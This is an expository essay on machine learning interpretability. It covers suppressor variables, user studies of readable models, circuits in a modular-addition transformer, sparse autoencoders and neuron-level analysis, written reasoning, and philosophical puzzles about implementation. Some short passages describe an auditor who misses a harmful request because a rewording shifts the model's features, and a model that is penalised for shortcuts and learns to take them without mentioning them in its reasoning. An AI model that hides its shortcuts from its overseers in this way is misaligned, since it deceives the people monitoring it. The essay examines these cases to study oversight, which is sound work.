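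The input $x_2$ cancels the interference in $x_1$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A high $x_2$ is not a sign of a low $y$ here, although most people would read a weight of −1 that way.

The same formula can also describe a case where that reading is true. Let $x_1$ be a household's income, $x_2$ its spending and $y$ its savings, and suppose that income and spending vary independently. The weights are still 1 and −1, but high spending is now a sign of low savings. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out that the same weights can remove noise in one dataset and combine separate pieces of evidence in another, so nobody can tell from the parameters alone which a model is doing.

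Someone who also has the data can often tell. Wilming and colleagues discuss a method that replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the interference example this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, y) = \mathrm{Var}(z) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(d, z) = 0,$$

while for the household the spending figure would be negative. The arithmetic is as mechanical as anything in the formal model, but it needs facts about the inputs that the formal model doesn't contain.

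Even a plain question such as "Does the output depend on $x_2$?" has two answers. If someone overwrites $x_2$ in a record, changing it from 1 to −1, the output rises by 2. If the interference itself changes from 1 to −1, $x_1$ falls by 2 as well and the output stays the same. A defender of the formal account could say that $x_2$'s role in producing the output is that the model subtracts it, and that the interference is a matter for whoever studies the sensor. This is right on a narrow reading of "role", but it doesn't settle which answer the question calls for.

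Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may subtract an amount for age. A doctor who reads the negative weight could then conclude that age protects against the disease. In hiring, a regulator who sees only a weight on sex or race can't tell whether the model uses the attribute itself as a predictor or is removing the attribute's influence from another input, such as a test score.

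Such examples show that one common way of reading weights is wrong, but a reader can still replay, check and edit the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore goes too far in concluding that they refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer of them to investigate, but warn that decision trees and additive models, in which each input has its own curve instead of a single weight, have the same problem.

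### Thousands of readable terms

Size can also make a model hard to read, even when each term is readable on its own. Suppose a lender's model uses 100 inputs, with one term for each input and one for every pair, to allow for combinations such as a debt together with a recent move. The model then has 5,050 terms. At two seconds per term, a person would need nearly three hours to work out one score. To say what a debt does to one applicant's score, the reader has to combine the 100 terms in which debt appears.

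Even a very long sum is easier to read without terms for pairs of inputs, because the effect of a debt is then a single number however many other inputs there are. Belle and Papantonis therefore count interactions as well as inputs when they judge a linear model. People can simulate a model with few inputs and interactions. If it has more, they can still explain it part by part, until it has so many that they need mathematical tools.

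For decision trees, Lipton separates the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions can have over a million leaves, but a loan applicant can follow the 20 tests on their own path, though some may make no difference to the result. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone would have to examine all the leaves. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees aren't inherently interpretable, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use his categories; *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

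### What people do with a visible model

Whether readable weights help anyone is partly an empirical question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them using a linear model. The model had either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed for almost every flat, so the groups differed only in how much of the model they saw.

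In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see two weights guessed best, while those who could see eight guessed worse than people who saw none. Seeing the simple model didn't lead people to follow it more closely, although they would have done better, on average, by copying its predictions.

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected a mistake caused by that weight less than people who couldn't. The model predicts far too high a price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms and adds 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

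Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights distracted people from noticing that the flat was unusual, and that people who could predict the model well also anchored on its inflated price. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor, and some of the 800 saw a warning that the flat was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one. The harm therefore seems fairly easy to prevent.

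The eight-input model also gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, much like the noise-cancelling weight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the negative weight may have confused people or made the model look wrong.

Visible weights can still help people find errors. The researchers designed the three-bathroom trap by reading the weights, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. They had training and time and were looking for a mistake, whereas their participants were laypeople working through a dozen flats for a small payment.

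In most newer experiments, showing people a model has had less effect than its designers hope. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed about half of them the curves of an additive model. Given a choice between the model and their own judgement, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of the rest. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting effects this small would have required about 1,300 to 2,000 people, so a modest benefit is still possible. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent.

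In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested understanding more directly. They gave 340 people a list of weights, a decision tree or both, as simplified models of a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. For wines, people predicted the network's output correctly 74.8 per cent of the time with the tree in view, but 63.9 per cent once it was removed. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People who had learned the weights were right 72.3 per cent of the time from memory. For mushrooms, people did better with the tree in view (78.7 per cent) than with the weights in view (65.6 per cent).

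They also asked people to change one property of a wine so that the network's answer would flip, which is the kind of counterfactual a refused applicant wants. People succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with the tree. Some of these failures occurred because the stand-ins didn't match the network exactly. But the results probably overstate how well the general public would do, because another 300 people failed a simple comprehension check and didn't take part.

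People do better when the model is very small and the question is easy. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), between 92 and 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected a short rule's prediction about loans or fraud. The readers still disagreed about which form of rule was most practical. Finance and risk professionals most often chose rules that give only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers preferred rules that use points.

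Explanations in terms that people already use may also help. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that showing people named concepts helped them make more accurate decisions with a model, although letting them correct those concepts could lead them to trust it too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied displays of AI advice, not readable models, but found a similar danger. A richer display made people more likely to follow advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time instead of 67.8, but overrode wrong advice 35.4 per cent of the time instead of 43.8.

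### Transparent to whom

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, offer an account that fits these results. They argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, because people also need background knowledge to reason from the visible parts to a conclusion. For example, they cite a finding that people shown a decision tree tend to pick the input in its first test as the most important, which isn't always correct. The small tree for the lender's decisions tests income first, but the refused applicant's debt was enough for refusal with or without an income.

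A person or an algorithm can do this reasoning. If a tree is too big to take in, software can extract one short rule, or compare two neighbouring leaves to find the change that would reverse a decision. The result is true of the model because it comes from the model's structure. Sokol and Vogt point out that this blurs the usual line between models that are interpretable from the start and models that need explaining afterwards. They also note that short-term memory holds only about seven items, so even a truthful extract has to be brief and therefore leaves things out.

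Their argument that transparency is not sufficient is convincing, but the claim that it is necessary needs a qualification. Transparency is necessary for understanding how a model works, but not for every true explanation of its decisions. Anyone who could submit all eight possible applications to the lender's network would learn that the application was refused because of debt, without seeing a single parameter. Sokol and Vogt allow that counterfactuals obtained by probing a model can be truthful, though partial.

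The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of readable models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, people should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Her definition of "interpretable" partly answers the problem of audience. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which adopts her definition, an interpretable model obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and these constraints differ from one field to another. A linear model with 5,050 terms would fail most such constraints, so it isn't a counterexample to her argument.

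*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) offers a fuller answer to Leslie's worry that simple models are too minimal. It disputes the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 claim that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin calls a model simple if it is small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes additive models and carefully optimised trees as well as linear models. An additive model, unlike a linear one, can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

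Her argument depends on noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine. For example, two borrowers can have identical files, but one repays and the other doesn't. When data is noisy, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training cases and do worse on new ones, so engineers have to use simpler kinds of model. Many different models then perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be readable. She says very small models do about as well as complicated black boxes on most noisy problems with data in tables. If so, a lender has little justification for using an opaque model.

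Rudin's own experience also suggests that experts who can read a model can help improve it, a benefit that the experiments on flats and bikes couldn't measure. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets as well as cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model. But power engineers could read the simpler model, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and improve overall accuracy. The engineers knew the subject and could change the model, whereas Bohlen's participants looked at a set of curves once before they started.

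The noise-cancelling weight is a harder case for Rudin's position. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says that interpretable models provide the reasoning process for each prediction. In the interference example, a reader could see that whole process, two inputs and a subtraction, and still misunderstand what $x_2$ was for. Rudin separates interpretability from causality and recommends other methods for finding out which inputs matter in the world. This separation is reasonable, but it means that even a model small enough to fit on an index card needs a second study before a doctor can say why age has a negative weight.

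Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. Image recognition has little noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a model can keep gaining accuracy as it grows more complicated. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, and nobody has a version of those networks that fits on an index card.

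## Finding the roles of parts in a trained neural network

No language model is small enough to write out in a few lines, so anyone who wants a semantic explanation of one has to work out what its parts do. A pump's role is fairly obvious because someone installed it to move water, but no one chose particular roles for the neurons of a trained network.

The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), defines a part's role, without assuming a designer, as whatever the part can do that helps explain something the whole system can do. The heart's role is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart also makes a noise, which doesn't help explain transport but could be its role in an explanation of the noises a body makes. A role is therefore always relative to an ability of the whole and to some account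 of that ability. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's activity may be his role in making one product but irrelevant to another.

The lender's credit network has two middle neurons. With yes-or-no inputs, $h_1$ is 1 for an applicant with a steady income and no debt, $h_2$ is 1 for an applicant with both a debt and an earlier default, and the score is $2h_1 - 3h_2 - 1$. One way to see what a neuron contributes is to ablate it, which means removing or overwriting it, and run the applicants again. Here ablation sets the neuron to zero:

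| Applicants | Normal score | Score without $h_1$ | Score without $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no debt (2 people) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Debt and earlier default (2 people) | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Everyone else (4 people) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without $h_1$, nobody gets a loan. Without $h_2$, two scores rise from −4 to −1, but the lender makes the same eight decisions. So $h_2$ has a role in producing the score, which is to penalise a debt combined with a default, but no role in producing the decision. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 0 to −2, it would refuse only the two people that $h_2$ picks out, so ablating $h_2$ would change decisions and ablating $h_1$ would not. The role of $h_2$ can therefore be calculated only once someone says which output they want explained.

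Cummins also holds that an account is more interesting if the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability being explained, if they are different in kind, and if a lot depends on how the parts are organised. Explaining the body's noise by saying that each organ makes a noise does badly on all three criteria. So does explaining a chatbot's flattery by pointing to its "flattery part", unless one can also say what simpler things that part does.

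### Guessing a role and testing it

Rabiza argues that people can explain networks with a strategy that has worked well in biology: divide the system into parts, match each operation to the part that carries it out, and combine the operations into a model of the whole. In practice, a researcher first chooses the parts, which may be neurons, layers or patterns of activity across many neurons. The researcher then guesses what one part does, often from the inputs that activate it, and tests the guess by intervening. This can mean ablating the part, or running the network on two inputs and copying the part's activity from one run into the other.

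The intervention is needed because a part can be easy to label and still contribute very little. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. Deleting readable neurons, such as "cat neurons" that respond to pictures of cats, didn't change the networks' performance by much.

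Swapping activity between runs can show the route by which an input affects the output. The refused applicant has an income, a debt and a default. For a second applicant, who differs only in having no debt, $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and the score is 1, so the lender approves the loan. Copying the second applicant's $h_2$ into the first one's run raises the score from −4 to −1, and copying $h_1$ instead raises it to −2. Neither change is enough for a loan, but copying both raises the score to 1. The debt therefore lowers the score by two routes, since it switches $h_1$ off and, together with the default, switches $h_2$ on. The minimal sufficient reason for the refusal was the debt alone, which doesn't show these routes.

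The −2, however, comes from a run in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1. No applicant can produce that combination, because one requires having no debt and the other requires having a debt. So although the arithmetic allows $h_2$ to overrule $h_1$, this cannot happen for any possible applicant.

Ablation has a similar problem, because the researcher has to choose a value to put in the part's place. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) discusses the usual options. Zero is arbitrary, and the part may never have taken that value during training. An average over many inputs, or a value taken from another input, is more natural but depends on which inputs the researcher used. In the credit network, the average of $h_2$ over the eight applicants is 0.25. Replacing $h_2$ with this average changes all eight scores, while replacing it with zero changes two, but neither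 replacement changes a decision.

A stricter test is to rebuild the part from the explanation of how it works. One of Rabiza's examples is a 2021 OpenAI project on a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image network. The researchers set out to write down the algorithm these neurons carry out and then implement it from scratch in a new network. Rebuilding the part would probably reveal an important gap in the explanation that a few ablations might not.

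### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success of this procedure is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and the remainder is 37.

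The network has a single layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Memorising the training pairs can't explain success on unseen ones, so the network must have learned some way of adding.

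Nanda and colleagues found that it adds angles. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The remainder takes care of itself, because 113 steps always end up back at the start.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. Its embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, contains their sines and cosines. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry, where $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$:

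$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112 a score. If $\gamma$ is the angle $w_k c$, the score is based on

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

This is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

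A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps away and eight steps of this size make almost one full turn. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. These reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

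This account does well by Cummins's standards, even though trigonometry may seem a strange way to explain addition because most people find it harder. No single part of the network can add modulo 113. Each part contributes a piece of a wave, and the network can add because of how these pieces are combined.

Some of the evidence comes from looking at the network without changing it. The embedding has noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts use five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency. Waves at the five frequencies account for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. These findings are suggestive, but some transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor also followed the brightness of a pixel, even though representing it wasn't their function.

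The interventions are more convincing. They use the loss, a measure of error that is 0 for a perfect network and about 4.7 for one that gives equal probability to each of 113 answers. The "ten patterns" in the table are the patterns of neuron activity that the output weights use to obtain a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
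| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing everything that is irrelevant according to the account makes the network slightly better, and removing what is essential makes it worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues also ablated the frequencies one at a time. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. A wrong account would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

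The account also explains the sudden improvement during training. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each stage. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes and gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers, so the cause of the jump was not obvious from accuracy alone.

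The formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, and the analysis took a lot of manual work even though the network performs only one simple task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same sums.

Success depends heavily on how the researcher divides up the network's activity. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers analysed such networks with the same waves, they found every frequency at once and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a version of them exists for remainders. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is the remainder of $3^2$ and 4 is the remainder of $3^4$, so their product has the same remainder as $3^6$, which is 1. If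 the analyst relabels each number by its exponent before looking for waves, a few frequencies stand out, the neurons fall into clear groups, and the network can be seen to add exponents on a circle. Relabelling changes none of the numbers in the network's trace, so the earlier lack of clear structure came more from the researchers' method than from the network.

### Replacement networks

A language model doesn't have one task with a known answer, so nobody can guess in advance which patterns to look for. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, Anthropic researchers described neurons, the obvious parts to start with, as a poor unit for human understanding. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic. A common explanation was superposition,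 the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

The usual remedy has been to train a second network, a replacement network, to imitate part of the model in a more readable way. If $h$ is the list of numbers that enters the replacement network, its output is

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

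The entries of $\phi(\cdot)$ are its features. There are many more features than entries in $h$, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. The two main types of model that learn such features are the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce $h$ itself, and the transcoder, which is trained to reproduce what a layer of the original model's neurons computes from $h$. Software then labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

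Anthropic (2025) uses such features for circuit tracing, which identifies the features and then describes how they interact to produce an output. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that, in this work, researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They found activity for words that rhyme with "grab it" as early as the break between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second line, which they couldn't have learned from the final list of word probabilities. They had expected the rhyme to come up only when the model reached the last word.

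In earlier work, the company tested a feature that researchers had associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they boosted it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. This supports the label, but the test is fairly blunt because it only shows what the feature does at an artificially high level. The feature's role in an ordinary answer could be more subtle.

A feature's role is also, first of all, its role in the replacement network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how well such networks match the models they imitate and how stable their features are. It describes a safety auditor who reads the active features to decide whether to block a request about culturing a pathogen. When the request is slightly reworded, the most active features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

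They measured this instability in five families of open models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. They defined overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, swapping one word for a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so the two lists shared only about eight or nine of their 20 features. A transcoder on the same model was much more stable, with an overlap of 0.70 in its worst layer.

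GPT-2 is itself unstable, so the replacement network may not be the only source of this instability. The same kind of synonym swap changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time, and a good imitation of an unstable model should be unstable too. Ladner and Althoff make the converse point with an imaginary replacement network whose features are always the same. It would be perfectly stable, but the auditor would learn nothing about the model from it.

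They therefore measure faithfulness separately, as the largest gap between what the replacement network computes and what the model computes across a neighbourhood of similar inputs. For GPT-2, the gap grew so large in the later layers that they doubt the features still mean much there. Retraining one sparse autoencoder to account for such neighbourhoods cut the gap they could prove by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could guarantee that a feature would survive a rewording for only two or three of the top 20, probably, they think, because the model itself is fragile.

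One alternative is to train a more readable model. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) takes this approach. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others and a circuit has fewer connections to follow. The roles a researcher finds there belong to the model itself, but they don't necessarily carry over to a model trained without this restriction.

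### Back to the neurons

In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons, which the field had given up on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. They could therefore trace circuits through the model's own neurons, without having to ask whether a replacement network is faithful to the model.

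Part of the earlier pessimism arose because researchers had mostly labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them, whereas a part's role in Cummins's sense depends on what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron in a layer adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's running total. Its contribution can therefore have a consistent meaning even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated.

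*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in a Llama model that is involved in two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. A label based on the neuron's inputs would have to cover both computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is to add "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

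Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap could also steer a model's behaviour with single neurons about as well as with methods that need extra training, which is reasonable evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do.

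In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its original evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image network called InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

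thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90 per cent of cases have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary. The change from earlier work looks enormous. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. But thezvi warns that the old and new figures don't measure the same thing, so the improvement is partly a matter of definition.

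Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the definition. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the essay interesting but too loose about what counts as a single meaning. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but with enough such steps an ingenious person could connect almost anything.

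A good way to settle this is to use the description to make predictions. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. Nobody had chosen the description to fit those words, so they are better evidence for it than they would be for a label invented afterwards. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions more systematically, partly by checking whether they predict how strongly a neuron will fire. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that they can be described concisely.

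Nanda also worries that we could describe every neuron correctly and still miss what the neurons do together. In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might combine with one for socks to do something we would not expect from either label, such as contributing to a plan to take over the world. This is the same as Cummins's point about organisation. In the addition network, someone could correctly label every neuron as "a wave with $k = 14$" or "a wave with $k = 35$" and still not realise that the network adds.

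### Circuits that hold for every input in a region

Whatever the parts are, researchers usually check a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs. The credit network shows how this can go wrong. For the lender's decisions, $h_1$ is a complete circuit, because ablating $h_2$ never changes the result for any of the eight applicants. Now suppose the lender starts recording debt as a fraction of some maximum. An applicant has a steady income, an earlier default and a debt of 0.25. Then $h_1 = 0.75$, $h_2 = 0.25$ and the score is

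$$2(0.75) - 3(0.25) - 1 = -0.25,$$

so the lender refuses. Without $h_2$, the score would be 0.5 and the applicant would get the loan. A circuit that was right in every case anyone had checked turns out to be missing a part.

Hadad and colleagues use the same kind of solver that proves sufficient reasons to rule out such surprises. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's output for an input $z$, and let $f_C(z)$ be the output when everything outside the circuit $C$ stays at fixed values. They ask the solver to prove that

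$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every $z$ in a continuous region, where $\delta$ is the error they will tolerate. To do this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and have the solver look for any input on which the two disagree by more than $\delta$. They can also let the activity outside the circuit vary over everything the network could produce there, which makes the result less dependent on someone's choice of zero or an average.

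The experiments used image networks that solvers can handle. Circuits that other methods had found by sampling could fail after arbitrarily small changes to the input, while the new circuits were proven not to fail within the region. As with the proofs about inputs, the practical limit is that solvers can't yet handle a large language model.

Researchers also want circuits to be small, because a circuit that contains the whole network is faithful and useless. Removing parts one at a time, as with the facts in a loan application, doesn't necessarily give the smallest result. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines six parts by "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The parts are

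$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_2 \oplus x_2.$$

The first part computes $x_2$ and the others cancel out, so the output is always $x_2$. The first three parts form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves the first, which is faithful by itself. The second and fourth parts also form a faithful circuit, though neither computes $x_2$ directly. A proof of faithfulness is therefore not enough to establish a single account of how the network works.

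### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to get than a trace or a tested role, but it is a plain-English description that may or may not match what the model computes. It leaves out the billions of calculations behind each token, which a trace would record, and nobody has tested it by intervening on the model.

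Suppose the lender used a language model to write letters explaining its credit network's decisions, and the letter to the refused applicant gave the earlier default as the reason. The letter would be fluent and plausible but wrong. The lender could discover the error by rerunning the network, but not from the letter itself.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a letter is written after the decision, while a model writes its reasoning before its answer. The model uses the tokens it has already written as input for the next one, so the reasoning can affect the answer and have a role in Cummins's sense. Researchers can test that role much as they test a neuron's, for example by deleting a step or replacing it with a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step probably mattered less than it seemed to.

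Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. Even completely accurate written reasoning would therefore leave out most of the calculation.

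Training could also make a model's written reasoning less accurate. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies whenever the model's reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Shortcuts would appear in the reasoning less often either way, so someone who judged the training by the reasoning alone couldn't tell which had happened.

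## When one network supports several incompatible readings

Philosophers of mind argued about a similar problem in simpler devices long before anyone found two faithful circuits in one network. One such device has two input wires and an output wire, each carrying a low or high voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
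|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the logical operation AND, and the fifth is OR. Someone could know every physical fact about the device and still not know which of the two it computes, because nothing about a high voltage makes it a 1.

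This version of the argument is fairly harmless for a lender. If a high input means a missed payment, a high output means that both files show one. Under the opposite labelling, a low output means that at least one file is clean. These are two ways of reporting the same fact, and the lender's form already defines what the inputs stand for.

The philosopher Oron Shagrir gave a harder version in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), using a device with three voltage levels. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The device can be read as AND if medium counts as low, or as OR if medium counts as high. The neuron $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ in the network that compares two files has the same ambiguity, since its value is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, it detects that at least one file shows a missed payment. With a threshold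 between 1 and 2, it detects that both do. The two readings disagree about everyone with a missed payment in only one file.

Shagrir looked for an answer outside the device, in what its states represent. With a neuron, one can also look at how the rest of the network uses its value.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam took the worry much further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them). Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock also passes through a series of physical states as its atoms move, and no two are exactly alike. If we label the first one A, the second B, the third A again, and so on, the rock has gone through the automaton's sequence.

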